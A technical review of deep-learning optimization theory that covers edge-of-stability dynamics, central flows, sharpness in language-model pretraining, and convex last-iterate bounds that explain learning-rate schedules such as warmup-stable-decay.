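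With η = 0.01 the limit is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. After that, the loss resumed its decline, whereas on a quadratic it would have diverged. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss often rose from one step to the next but fell over the long run, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above.

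Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional architectures, each with two loss functions, and in a small Transformer trained on text. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the corresponding limit for momentum.

One experiment tests whether the learning rate causes the plateau. It starts with η = 2/200 and cuts the learning rate to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, when the sharpness has settled. The sharpness immediately begins to rise and stops only at the new limit. This would not happen if the sharpness had settled because the loss surface had no sharper regions left to reach.

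Keeping the sharpness below the limit of 2/η throughout training is possible but slow. When a VGG network, a standard image classifier, was trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with tiny steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit therefore requires a learning rate below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, which has a limit of 12.5, training took 329 steps.

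Sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers and language models use, it usually drops at the end of training, for the same reason as in logistic regression. Why sharpness rises remains unexplained.

### How oscillation lowers the curvature

The descent lemma and the calculation above use a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the third-order term explains why the run does not diverge. Suppose the weights have moved a distance x from a reference point w along the steepest direction q, the unit eigenvector that belongs to the sharpness S(w). The gradient there is approximately

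∇f(w + xq) ≈ ∇f(w) + x·S(w)·q + ½x²·∇S(w).

The second term sends the weights back across the valley and changes sign with x. The third term is the gradient of the sharpness multiplied by a factor of x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley and does not cancel. Each step of gradient descent therefore also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, by an amount proportional to x².

Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two numbers, the displacement x and the excess y of the sharpness over 2/η:

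x_{t+1} = −(1 + ηy_t)·x_t,

y_{t+1} = y_t + η(α − ½βx_t²).

Here α = −∇f·∇S measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖². While x is small, y rises by ηα per step. Once y is positive, x grows exponentially. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and it keeps falling until y is negative and the oscillation dies down. Then the sharpness rises again. After a change of variables, these are the predator-prey equations, with the oscillation as the predator and the excess sharpness as the prey.

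We can calculate the effect exactly for the two-weight network with loss (1 − uv)². Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by 1 − 4η²(1 − uv)², so larger errors shrink the imbalance faster. The sharpness at a solution is 2√((u² − v²)² + 4), so a smaller imbalance leads to a flatter solution.

Start at u = 2.2 and v = 0.5, where the loss is 0.01 and the solution with the same imbalance has sharpness 10. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and the run converges to a solution of sharpness 10 almost at once. With η = 0.25 the limit is 8, and the run cannot settle there:

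| Step | Loss | Sharpness of the solution with the current imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 0.479 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 0.883 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 0.143 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 0.0008 | 5.9 |

The loss rises almost ninetyfold before the run converges, and the final solution is flatter than stability at that learning rate requires. This happens only once because nothing in this small problem increases the sharpness again. In larger networks, progressive sharpening does, and the cycle repeats.

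Damian and colleagues prove that, under conditions they checked on standard networks, gradient descent stays close to the path of a constrained method that minimizes the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their analysis assumes that only one eigenvalue has reached the limit.

### Central flows

Usually several eigenvalues reach 2/η, and the oscillations along their eigenvectors interact, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore give up on predicting individual steps and describe the average of the weights over a short stretch of training. Over such a stretch x averages to zero, while x² averages to some variance σ². Averaging the Taylor expansion gives a differential equation for the smoothed weights, the central flow:

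dw/dt = −η[∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

The variance σ² follows from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Oscillation must therefore lower the sharpness as fast as training raises it, which happens only when σ² is 2α/β, the balance point of Damian and colleagues' equations. With this value, the flow follows the negative gradient minus the part that would raise the sharpness. If several eigenvalues equal 2/η, a covariance matrix replaces σ². If none does, σ² is zero and the equation becomes gradient flow, the path of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

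The loss along the central flow never rises, even where the loss of the actual run does. The two differ because the run bounces between the walls of a valley while the flow moves along its floor. In a direction with curvature 2/η, an oscillation of variance σ² adds ½·(2/η)·σ² = σ²/η to the average loss. Cohen and colleagues compare the loss on the valley floor to the loss after a cut in the learning rate. Part of the drop in loss at the end of a schedule can therefore come from shrinking oscillations that would occur even without gradient noise. Under the previous section's scaling law, the drop comes from fading noise instead.

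The flow also separates two effects of the learning rate. A larger η moves the weights faster, but it restricts them to flatter regions, which may rule out the direct route downhill. For the VGG network, gradient flow needed 14.91 units of intrinsic time, while the run at η = 0.16 took 329 steps, or about 53 units (329 × 0.16). The restriction therefore made the route about 3.5 times longer, but each step was at least 178 times larger than any that avoids the restriction.

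Cohen and colleagues compared the flow with real training runs on six architectures, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and a text-style Transformer, using small image and sorting tasks. For the vision transformer at η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached the same value around step 3,600. The flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while gradient flow drifted far from them. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss and the variance of the oscillation in each unstable direction.

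The central flow matches real training less closely as the learning rate grows. At very large learning rates, the real run sometimes diverges in the middle of training, but the central flow never does. The match is also worse with cross-entropy than with squared error, and with activation functions that have kinks. The derivation is heuristic, so the evidence for it is the accuracy of its predictions. In June 2026 slides hosted by ELLIIT, Cohen still describes the analysis as non-rigorous.

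*Edge Flow* (2026) refines the approach by letting the size of the oscillation evolve with a delay. It therefore reproduces the sharpness overshooting 2/η when it first reaches that limit, whereas the central flow caps the sharpness at exactly 2/η. When several directions are unstable, the sharpness in real runs settles somewhat above 2/η, and Edge Flow shows a similar but smaller excess. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) connects three such descriptions.

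### Adaptive methods

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, and RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divide each weight's learning rate by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Their stability depends on the curvature after this rescaling. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) extended the edge-of-stability finding to full-batch training with these methods. For RMSProp, the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian settles near 2 divided by the learning rate.

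In adaptive methods, oscillations restore stability in two ways. They lower the curvature, as in gradient descent, and they enlarge the gradients, which reduces the effective step size. RMSProp therefore reaches the edge of stability even on a quadratic, where the curvature cannot change.

The simplest case is normalized gradient descent, which moves a fixed distance η at every step, on the quadratic ½λx². Near the minimum, the weight x can end up alternating between η/2 and −η/2. The gradient there has size λη/2, so the effective learning rate, the step size divided by the gradient size, is 2/λ. This is the largest learning rate that gradient descent could use without diverging. Doubling η doubles both the distance between the two points and the size of the gradient, so the effective learning rate stays the same.

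Cohen and colleagues derive the same result for a version of RMSProp with one effective learning rate for all weights. At the edge of stability, this rate averages 2/S(w), whatever η the user chose. But η still matters because it sets how strongly the oscillations reduce the sharpness. In their runs, a larger η often slowed training at first but later allowed longer steps, since the weights had reached flatter regions. When they removed the sharpness reduction from the flow and kept everything else, the loss fell more slowly in the long run.

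This view complicates the local-flatness explanation. Fox, Schmidt and others treat flat regions as a property of the loss that a good learning-rate rule can use. If the learning rate shapes the curvature, the optimizer also affects whether the run reaches a flat region at all.

### Why 1/L is circular

If a practitioner trains with learning rate η at the edge of stability and then measures the sharpness, it will be about 2/η. Substituting this value for L in the textbook rule gives η/2. If the practitioner trains again with η/2, the sharpness rises to 4/η, and the rule gives η/4. For the VGG network, starting from 0.16, this would continue for eight halvings, until the learning rate was too low for the sharpness to reach the limit.

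Updating the learning rate during training doesn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues tried setting it to the inverse of the current sharpness, η_t = 1/S(w_t), which is supposed to be the best choice for a single step, but a constant learning rate equal to the inverse of the initial sharpness did much better. The update rule keeps the sharpness at half the stability limit, so nothing stops progressive sharpening, and each increase in sharpness shortens the next steps.

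The descent lemma also fails at these settings, because the decrease it guarantees per step is zero when L = 2/η, and above that it allows the loss to rise. Replacing the global L with the local sharpness does not help, since the local sharpness itself rises to 2/η. Directional curvature does not help either, because the curvature along the full-batch gradient also settles at 2/η, according to a result of Lee and Jang cited in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024). Zhang and colleagues' analysis of gradient descent under (L₀, L₁)-smoothness does not cover these runs, because it relies on the loss falling at every step.

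The central flow does not supply a convergence bound for such runs either. It describes how a run proceeds from its current weights, and computing it takes far more work than training, because it requires the leading eigenvectors and third derivatives throughout the run. A practitioner therefore cannot use it to calculate a good learning rate in advance. It does suggest that a rise in the loss is not by itself a reason to lower the learning rate.

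### Small batches

Most training uses small batches, and Cohen and colleagues noted in 2021 that the sharpness then usually stays below 2/η instead of settling there. Smaller batches keep it lower still. This could suggest that ordinary SGD runs safely inside the stable region.

Andreyev and Beneventano argue against this conclusion with a different measure, batch sharpness. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches and weighted by the squared size of the gradient. In their experiments, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there for every batch size, while the sharpness of the full loss levelled off below that value.

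A one-variable example shows how batch sharpness can differ from the curvature of the full loss. Suppose half the training examples have the loss x² and the other half have a loss of zero. The full loss is ½x², with curvature 1, so full-batch gradient descent is stable for any η below 2. SGD on single examples multiplies x by 1 − 2η half the time and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so the expected value of x² shrinks only if η is below 1. The batch sharpness is 2 because only the curved examples have a gradient. Dividing 2 by the batch sharpness gives the correct limit of 1.

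Batch noise makes SGD oscillate even on a stable quadratic, so oscillation alone is not evidence of an edge of stability. To distinguish noise from instability, Andreyev and Beneventano changed the settings in the middle of a run. If noise is the only cause, a higher learning rate makes the oscillations somewhat larger. They found that when training was at the edge, raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch made the loss spike, after which the batch sharpness returned to 2/η. The full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new limits, so it could not have triggered the spike. Adding Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients did not hold the sharpness down in the same way, even when the noise had the same covariance as SGD's.

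These experiments covered image classification with plain SGD, mostly on subsets of CIFAR-10. They did not explain how far below 2/η the full-batch sharpness settles. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this gap.

### Language models

Measuring the sharpness of a large language model takes a lot of computation, and until recently most studies stopped at around 10 million parameters. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far the weights can move along the current update before the loss rises. It defines the critical sharpness as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate that raises the loss. Finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

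Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style models with AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, on a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Warmup pushed the rescaled sharpness down, the constant phase held it at the stability limit, and it rose again as the learning rate decayed. The limit for AdamW is (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where η is the learning rate, γ the weight decay, and β₁ the momentum coefficient. With β₁ = 0.9, (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) is 19. The critical sharpness followed a similar pattern but stayed below the limit in the constant phase. In checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, they found that progressive sharpening continued throughout training.

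In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) test how close training is to the edge without needing a formula for the limit. At a checkpoint, they replace the loss with its quadratic approximation and continue training on that at several multiples of the actual learning rate. In one of their runs, training on the approximation stayed as stable as training on the real loss at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the run was close to the edge.

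Before this test, they had to remove another source of divergence. Along a direction with negative curvature −κ, each step on the quadratic model multiplies the error by 1 + ηκ, which exceeds 1 for every positive learning rate η. All their language models had such directions at every stage they describe, yet the real loss remained stable. They call this the edge of convexity. A lower learning rate only delays the divergence of the quadratic model, so overly long steps don't fully explain the mismatch with theory.

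Across models of up to 787 million parameters, Cai and colleagues found the edge of stability in most settings. It disappeared when the learning rate became small enough, for example after decay, or when the batch was too small. The minimum batch size increased with the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few steps. Their result for decay is consistent with that of Kalra and colleagues if the sharpness rises more slowly than the stability limit during decay. The learning rate's effect on the curvature would then matter most in the long constant phase with large batches, and the usual stability condition could hold again near the end of the run.

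The choice of optimizer also matters. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained one model with many optimizers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1, and found that loss and sharpness evolved similarly across runs until they neared the edge of stability. The optimizers differ at the edge, and *The Road Taken* (2026) reports that some settle far from the predicted limit. It suggests that the formula for that limit should use the curvature along the update instead of the largest eigenvalue.

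The disagreement is clearest for Muon, an optimizer now widely used to pretrain language models, which rescales whole weight matrices rather than individual weights. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the usual plateau of the rescaled sharpness disappears, possibly because Muon's updates line up poorly with the steepest directions. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version without momentum on models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters, and finds that a generalized sharpness suited to Muon does level off. But that plateau did not determine how the loss balances from step to step or how successive updates line up, so both must be measured separately.

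## The view that worst-case convex theory already predicts the shape of training curves

The descent lemma guarantees no progress once the sharpness reaches 2/η, but some convergence bounds don't depend on it. The DG/√T guarantee for SGD requires only convexity and an upper limit G on the size of the stochastic gradients. It contains no curvature constant, and its proof allows the loss to rise from one step to the next. Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, argue that such bounds support schedules that practitioners use, provided that the bounds apply to the weights practitioners keep. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, find that a bound of this kind also reproduces the shape of language models' loss curves.

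Both claims can hold even if the bound is not close to the loss. A bound that is twice the actual loss for every schedule still ranks the schedules correctly and can show when the loss will fall during a run.

Depending on the assumptions, earlier theory recommends a constant learning rate or one that shrinks like 1/√t or 1/t, and all three work poorly on deep networks. Defazio and colleagues say this is because most proofs do not cover the last iterate, and those that do often replace the changing size of the gradients with a crude constant.

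### A bound for the last iterate under any schedule

Write the learning rate at step t as γη_t, where the numbers η_t give the shape of the schedule and γ is the base learning rate. Let S_k be the sum of η_t from step k to the final step T, and let Q_k be the sum of η_t² over the same steps. For convex losses, Defazio and colleagues prove that the expected excess loss of the last iterate is at most

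D²/(2γS₁) + (γG²/2)·B, where B = Q₁/S₁ + Σ η_k·Q_k/(S_k·S_{k+1})

and the sum runs from k = 1 to T − 1. The original version keeps the expected squared gradient of each step instead of a single G².

This bound has a distance term, D²/(2γS₁), and a noise term, as does the bound for a constant learning rate. The first part of the noise term, Q₁/S₁, also appears in the standard bound on the average loss over a run. The sum is the extra term that comes from keeping the last iterate.

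The sum comes from turning the average loss over all steps, weighted by η_t, into the loss at step T. This is done by dropping step 1 from the average, then step 2, and so on until only step T remains. Dropping step k raises the average by η_k/S_{k+1} times the amount by which the average from step k onwards exceeds the loss at x_k. The standard proof bounds this excess when x_k replaces the solution x*. The starting distance is then zero, so only noise remains, and the excess is at most γG²Q_k/(2S_k). Multiplying the two factors gives one term of the sum.

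The best base learning rate under the bound is γ = D/(G√(S₁B)), where the distance and noise terms are equal. It gives a final excess loss of at most DG·√(B/S₁). D and G cancel in the ratio of two schedules' best base rates, so the theory predicts this ratio without any unknown constants.

### Where the logarithm comes from

With a constant schedule, every η_t is 1 and the term for step k is 1/(T − k). So B = 1 + (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T − 1)), which grows like ln T. For T = 50,000, the harmonic sum is 11.4 and the bound is √12.4, or 3.52, in units of DG/√T. About the last 170 steps contribute half of the harmonic sum. Their noise remains in the final weights because few steps follow to average it out.

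Linear decay makes η_t proportional to the number of steps left. Every term of the sum is then about 4/(3T), so the sum is 4/3 and contains no logarithm. With Q₁/S₁ = ⅔, this gives B = 2 and S₁ = T/2, and the bound is 2.00.

The learning rate needs to decay only at the end, as in a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Suppose there is no warmup, and the learning rate is constant for 40,000 steps and then falls linearly to zero over 10,000. Those last 10,000 steps contribute 1.3, compared with 9.8 of the 11.4 under a constant schedule. The first 40,000 steps contribute slightly more than before, 1.9 instead of 1.6, because the learning rates after them add up to less. The resulting bound is 2.16.

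For long runs in which the decay takes up a fraction c of the steps, the sums simplify to

2·√((1 + ½·ln((2 − c)/c))/(2 − c)).

A logarithm remains, but it depends on c and not on T. A decay of 1 percent gives 2.71, already much better than the constant schedule, 5 percent gives 2.41, and 50 percent gives 2.03. Evaluating the same sums for a cosine schedule allows a comparison at T = 50,000:

| Schedule | Best base learning rate, in units of D/(G√T) | Bound on the final excess loss, in units of DG/√T |
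|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.28 | 3.52 |
| WSD, 20 percent decay | 0.51 | 2.16 |
| Cosine | 0.97 | 2.06 |
| Linear decay | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Schaipp and colleagues' closed formula for WSD gives 2.67 instead of 2.16. It is valid but loose, because one step of the proof adds up the reciprocals of all integers in a range where only every second one occurs. In an appendix example with T = 100,000, they conclude that the constant for WSD is roughly twice that of linear decay and a third of that of the constant schedule. These ratios leave out the square root, and a 0.9 under the root should be 2.2. With both errors corrected, the closed formula gives 2.67 for WSD, compared with 2.00 for linear decay and 3.62 for the constant schedule, so the ratios are 1.3 and 0.74. The plotted curves are unaffected because they come from the sums, not the closed formula.

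### How far the bound is from the true worst case

For linear decay, the bound is twice as high as it needs to be on long runs. Defazio and colleagues use a different proof to show that SGD with the learning rate (D/(G√T))·(1 − t/T) has an expected final excess loss of at most DG/√T. The constant 1 is the best possible for convex functions with gradients no larger than G.

Linear decay does this well because it works much like averaging. If constant-rate SGD visits T points, the gradient from step t affects T − t of them, so its weight in their average is 1 − t/T. A linearly decaying learning rate gives the gradient from step t the same weight in the last iterate.

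The logarithm in the bound for constant learning rates is part of the true worst case. Zamani and Glineur (2023), in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods*, computed the exact worst case for gradient descent without noise and constructed a function that attains it. At T = 50,000 and the best constant rate, it is about 1.9 in units of DG/√T, so the general bound of 3.52 is again nearly twice the exact value. A constant rate is 1.8 times worse than linear decay under the general bound and 1.9 times worse under the exact results. This agreement is the best theoretical support for the claim that a bound can be wrong in value but right in its comparisons.

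The logarithmic factor for a constant learning rate disappears in problems with few variables. *A Minimax Analysis of the Last Iterate of the SubGradient Method* (Beretta, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) shows that without noise the worst-case error is of order √(min(d, ln T)/T) for d variables. At T = 50,000, ln T is 10.8, so the logarithm applies to any network with more than a dozen weights. *Sharp Last-Iterate Bounds for the Stochastic subGradient Method* (Beretta, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise brings most of the logarithm back even in small problems, leaving a factor of √(ln T/ln ln T) in every fixed dimension of two or more.

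To match the best possible bound, a schedule must also be designed for a run of known length. Zamani and Glineur prove that no single sequence of learning rates is optimal at every stopping time. If the first learning rate is optimal for a single step, the worst-case error after two steps is at least 0.5785, whereas a schedule designed for two steps reaches 0.5774. The difference is tiny here, but for long runs it brings a logarithmic factor back into the bound.

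### The match with language-model training

Schaipp and colleagues compare the bound with training runs from *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024). Those runs train a Llama-style transformer with 210 million parameters, using AdamW, for several run lengths. Hägele is an author of both papers. The comparison is visual, with the bound for D = G = 1 placed next to the measured validation loss and neither fitted to the other.

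The most striking similarity is that both the validation loss under WSD and the bound stay high through the constant phase and fall sharply once the decay begins. With the best base rate for T = 50,000, the bound is 4.35 after 40,000 steps and 2.16 at the end. Its distance term falls only from 1.21 to 1.08, while its noise term falls from 3.13 to 1.08. If the theory is right, the decay mostly removes noise that was hiding earlier progress.

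Tuned cosine and WSD schedules also reach almost identical final losses. Hägele and colleagues found this at every run length, using a WSD schedule that held the learning rate constant and then decayed it linearly over the last 20 percent of steps. In the bound, the two schedules differ by 5 percent of the excess loss.

The third similarity is less likely to be a coincidence. In those experiments, the best base learning rate for WSD was about half the best one for cosine, and the table gives 0.51 and 0.97, a ratio of 1.9. Schaipp and colleagues found the same factor of two when they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset.

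The theory also predicts that the best base learning rate shrinks as 1/√T. The plotted 210M runs cannot test this, because they use 0.001 for cosine and 0.0005 for WSD at every training length. Schaipp and colleagues instead rely on experiments by Shen and colleagues (*Power scheduler*, 2024).

The agreement seems weaker across run lengths than within a run. If the excess loss shrinks as 1/√T, a run four times as long should halve it. To judge how much their improvements matter, Schaipp and colleagues use a scaling law in which the part of the loss that depends on training data is proportional to the number of tokens to the power −0.37. Quadrupling the data divides this part by only about 1.7. The exponent comes from other models and depends on a fitted minimum loss, so the mismatch is weak evidence at most.

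With a constant G, the theory also gives the same curves for convolutional image networks and language models. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026), however, reports that on a convolutional image network, WSD matched cosine only when the decay took up at least 35 percent of the steps. For language models, 20 percent or less is enough.

### Checking that the match is not an accident

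The agreement between theory and measurement depends on analysing the last iterate. Schaipp and colleagues find that the standard bound on the best iterate, which omits the sum in B, gives curves that do not resemble the measured ones. This bound also ranks the schedules in nearly the opposite order. In units of DG/√T, it is 1.00 for a constant rate, 1.03 for WSD, 1.15 for linear decay and 1.22 for cosine, so decay never helps. It also gives a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.9 between the best base rates for cosine and WSD.

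The drop also requires gradients that do not vanish. Schaipp and colleagues simulated 400 steps with an assumed gradient size that either stayed constant or shrank as 1/√t or 1/t. The sudden drop was clearly visible only for the constant size. With shrinking gradients, the bound for WSD was also well below the one for cosine, which does not match the language-model runs. Gradients plausibly do not vanish in language models, because their gradient noise persists, but the theory should fit less well when a model interpolates its training data.

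An upper bound could drop because of the way the proof works, even if the true worst case does not. To rule this out, Schaipp and colleagues used the PEPit package to compute lower bounds on the worst-case loss of gradient descent over all convex functions with gradients no larger than G. The runs had only 60 steps because the computation grows quickly with the number of steps. The computed worst case also dropped as the learning rate decayed, and the cosine and WSD schedules ended at nearly the same value.

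Because that result is still an envelope, they also ran gradient descent on a single convex problem with two variables, minimizing the largest error in 20 random linear equations. The loss has kinks where the largest error switches from one equation to another. With WSD, the loss dropped suddenly when the decay began.

The function G|x| shows why. Its gradient has size G everywhere except at the minimum, so gradient descent with a constant learning rate γ ends up jumping back and forth between two points γG apart on either side of the minimum. The average loss over the two points is γG²/2, so halving γ halves the average. The drop can therefore occur without a neural network or random gradients, as long as the gradient stays large near the minimum.

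### The assumptions that the runs violate

The theorem covers SGD, but the language-model curves come from AdamW. Schaipp and colleagues call this perhaps the most glaring limitation of their work. In response, they prove a similar bound for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes SGD. They also cite evidence that SGD can train most of a language model's parameters equally well, and that recent variants of SGD close the gap to Adam on transformers. Their ImageNet runs used SGD with momentum and showed both the drop and the factor of two, but those runs passed over the data many times, so generalization also affects their validation curves.

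Defazio and colleagues' version of their theorem for methods like Adam replaces D with a quantity that depends on the path of the run, so it does not give a guarantee before training starts.

The objection about convexity is more serious. Defazio and colleagues note that a last-iterate guarantee is provably impossible for general non-convex losses, so no theorem of the same kind can cover them. In their view, theory should guide practice, and a simplified setting with precise predictions does this better than one that includes pathological cases. Schaipp and colleagues point to work suggesting that neural network losses may be reasonably close to convex, but when they discuss the reason for the match, they write, "At this point we have no explanation". The GPT-2 runs of Tran and colleagues violated the inequality behind the convex proofs, which makes an explanation harder to find.

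Successful predictions support a theory less strongly than satisfied assumptions do, but predictions can be tested, and both groups have used the theory to choose schedules and learning rates for new runs.

### The river-valley account

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the same drop by the geometry of the loss, which it describes as a valley with steep sides and a river that descends gently along the bottom. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly along the river but makes them bounce between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high. Lowering the learning rate lets the weights settle near the river, and the loss falls to reflect the progress already made along it.

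The river is a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest direction of the Hessian. The theorems for SGD also assume that the river is straight, and that noise acts equally in all the steep directions but not along the river. While the learning rate is constant, the expected loss is approximately the loss at a point on the river plus a hill part. The point's position along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates so far. The hill part is proportional to the learning rate and to the number of steep directions. When the learning rate decays at a suitable pace, the hill part shrinks in proportion to it, and the weights keep moving down the river.

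To look for the valley directly, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters at a constant learning rate and saved its weights after 20 and 25 billion tokens. Along the straight line between the two sets of weights, the loss first fell and then rose, as it would across a valley. When they instead let the learning rate decay over the last 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the first set to the second. Both results are compatible with convex theory.

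Wen and colleagues go beyond the convex bound by proposing that predictable tokens create the flat directions and uncertain tokens the steep ones. They prove this for a toy language that pairs cities with the names of their residents. At the optimum, the total curvature for a city is 1 − Σp², where the p's are the probabilities of its names. With two names, the curvature is about 0.02 if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.42, about 21 times as much, if they are 0.7 and 0.3.

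When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on such a language, learning rate decay tended to reduce the loss more for cities with more uncertain names (rank correlation 0.39). For cities with nearly certain names, the loss was slightly lower when the learning rate stayed high. The effect goes in the predicted direction, but the correlation is modest and the language is artificial.

*Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* also reports that, in both a language model and a convolutional network, one direction accounts for most of the variance of the weights within each phase. This is consistent with a river-shaped loss landscape, but it is weak evidence for one, since a random walk in many dimensions also has about 60 percent of its variance in one direction.

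The two accounts are compatible. The simplest river valley of Wen and colleagues, a parabola in one direction and a constant slope in the other, is convex. The convex bound predicts the factor of two between base learning rates, which the river theorems cannot predict without information about how the loss falls along the river. But predicting which tokens benefit from decay requires the river account, because the convex bound covers only the total loss.

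The functional scaling law of Li and colleagues also has a part that depends on the sum of the learning rates and a noise part that fades when the learning rate falls, so we cannot tell the three apart from the drop alone. A better test would be to measure how the best constant learning rate changes with the horizon T. In the convex bound, it shrinks as 1/√T on every problem, apart from the logarithm. In the scaling law, it shrinks as T^(−s/(1+s)), where s is larger for easier targets, so it should fall faster than 1/√T on easy targets and more slowly on hard ones.

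## Do real training runs satisfy the inequalities that the proofs use?

The convex bound reproduces the shape of language models' loss curves, but the inequalities behind it may still fail. If they hold up to a constant factor, the theory fits loosely; otherwise, something else must produce the resemblance. Nobody can test convexity over a space of 100 million dimensions, and it is certainly false for neural networks. But a proof uses its assumptions only at the weights a run visits and at a reference point, usually the solution, so researchers can measure the inequalities there.

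### What the proofs need along a run

Tran and colleagues did this for three quantities. One is the convexity ratio, which comes from the standard proof for SGD. If g_t is the stochastic gradient at step t, one step changes the squared distance to any fixed point y by −2η g_t·(x_t − y) + η²‖g_t‖², the same expansion as in the proof for interpolating models. Adding this up over T steps and dropping the final distance, which cannot be negative, gives

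Σ g_t·(x_t − y) ≤ ‖x_0 − y‖²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ‖g_t‖².

This is algebra and holds for every loss function. The proof uses convexity only when it sets y = x* and replaces the left side with the sum of the excess losses, which for a convex function is no larger on average. Dividing the left side by that sum gives the convexity ratio from the first section. If this ratio is a positive number K below 1, the bound only loosens by a factor of 1/K.

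The other two quantities come from proofs for smooth non-convex losses, which use the descent lemma. The smoothness estimate is the change in the gradient between successive weights, measured on the same minibatch, divided by the distance between those weights. For SGD it has to stay below 2/η. The update correlation is the inner product of the latest update, x_{t+1} − x_t, with the gradient at the new weights on a fresh minibatch. Reusing the old minibatch would bias this product downwards, because the update already contains that minibatch's noise. According to the usual proofs, the product should be negative on average.

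Tran and colleagues measured these quantities under SGD with momentum and under AdamW. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also trained two language models, BERT with 110 million parameters and GPT-2 with 124 million, each for a million steps with learning-rate warmup and linear decay.

| Quantity | What the proof needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity ratio | At least 1, or a positive K at the cost of a factor 1/K | Above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 on BERT; negative on ImageNet and GPT-2 |
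| Smoothness estimate | Below 2/η for SGD | 10³ to 10⁶ in many runs |
| Update correlation | Negative on average | Positive in almost every network run |

The convex proof therefore still works on CIFAR-10, with a bound at most twice as loose, and on BERT, with a bound at most ten times as loose. It gives no bound on the other two tasks. Tran and colleagues later retitled the paper *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning*. In the abstract, they now emphasize that the key identities of convex analysis often hold in practice, while smoothness-based analyses mostly fail. In the conclusion, they are more pessimistic and still state that the commonly assumed identities do not hold in most cases.

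### How much the smoothness results rule out

Whether a smoothness estimate is too large depends on the learning rate. Tran and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for SGD on both image tasks. The limit without momentum is then 20, so an estimate of 1,000 is far too high. They used 0.0001 for GPT-2, which raises the limit to 20,000, so an estimate of a few thousand would be acceptable.

The estimate also depends on the learning rate and the stage of training, not just on the loss. It rose whenever the schedule lowered the learning rate. With a constant rate, it usually dropped early, then climbed to a ceiling and stayed there. When Tran and colleagues repeated some of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the estimate followed the sharpness closely. This is the edge of stability again, so there is no single L to put into a bound.

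The positive update correlation matters less than it seems to, at least for convex theory. For a convex function, the change in the loss over a step is at most the update correlation, ∇f(x_{t+1})·(x_{t+1} − x_t). Once noise stops the loss from falling, this product cannot be negative on average. For example, SGD on ½x² with a learning rate of 0.1 and gradient noise of variance 1 settles at an average loss of 0.026 and an average update correlation of +0.005, even though ½x² satisfies all the textbook assumptions. The DG/√T guarantee does not require a negative value. The measurement does rule out the argument that each step makes progress because the gradient term outweighs the curvature term.

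The one exception among the networks was GPT-2 trained on the Pile, a large collection of texts, where the correlation was negative. It turned positive when Tran and colleagues shuffled the data or switched to another dataset. They did not determine why. A likely cause is that neighbouring batches in unshuffled data resemble each other, which would bring back the bias that the fresh minibatch is meant to remove.

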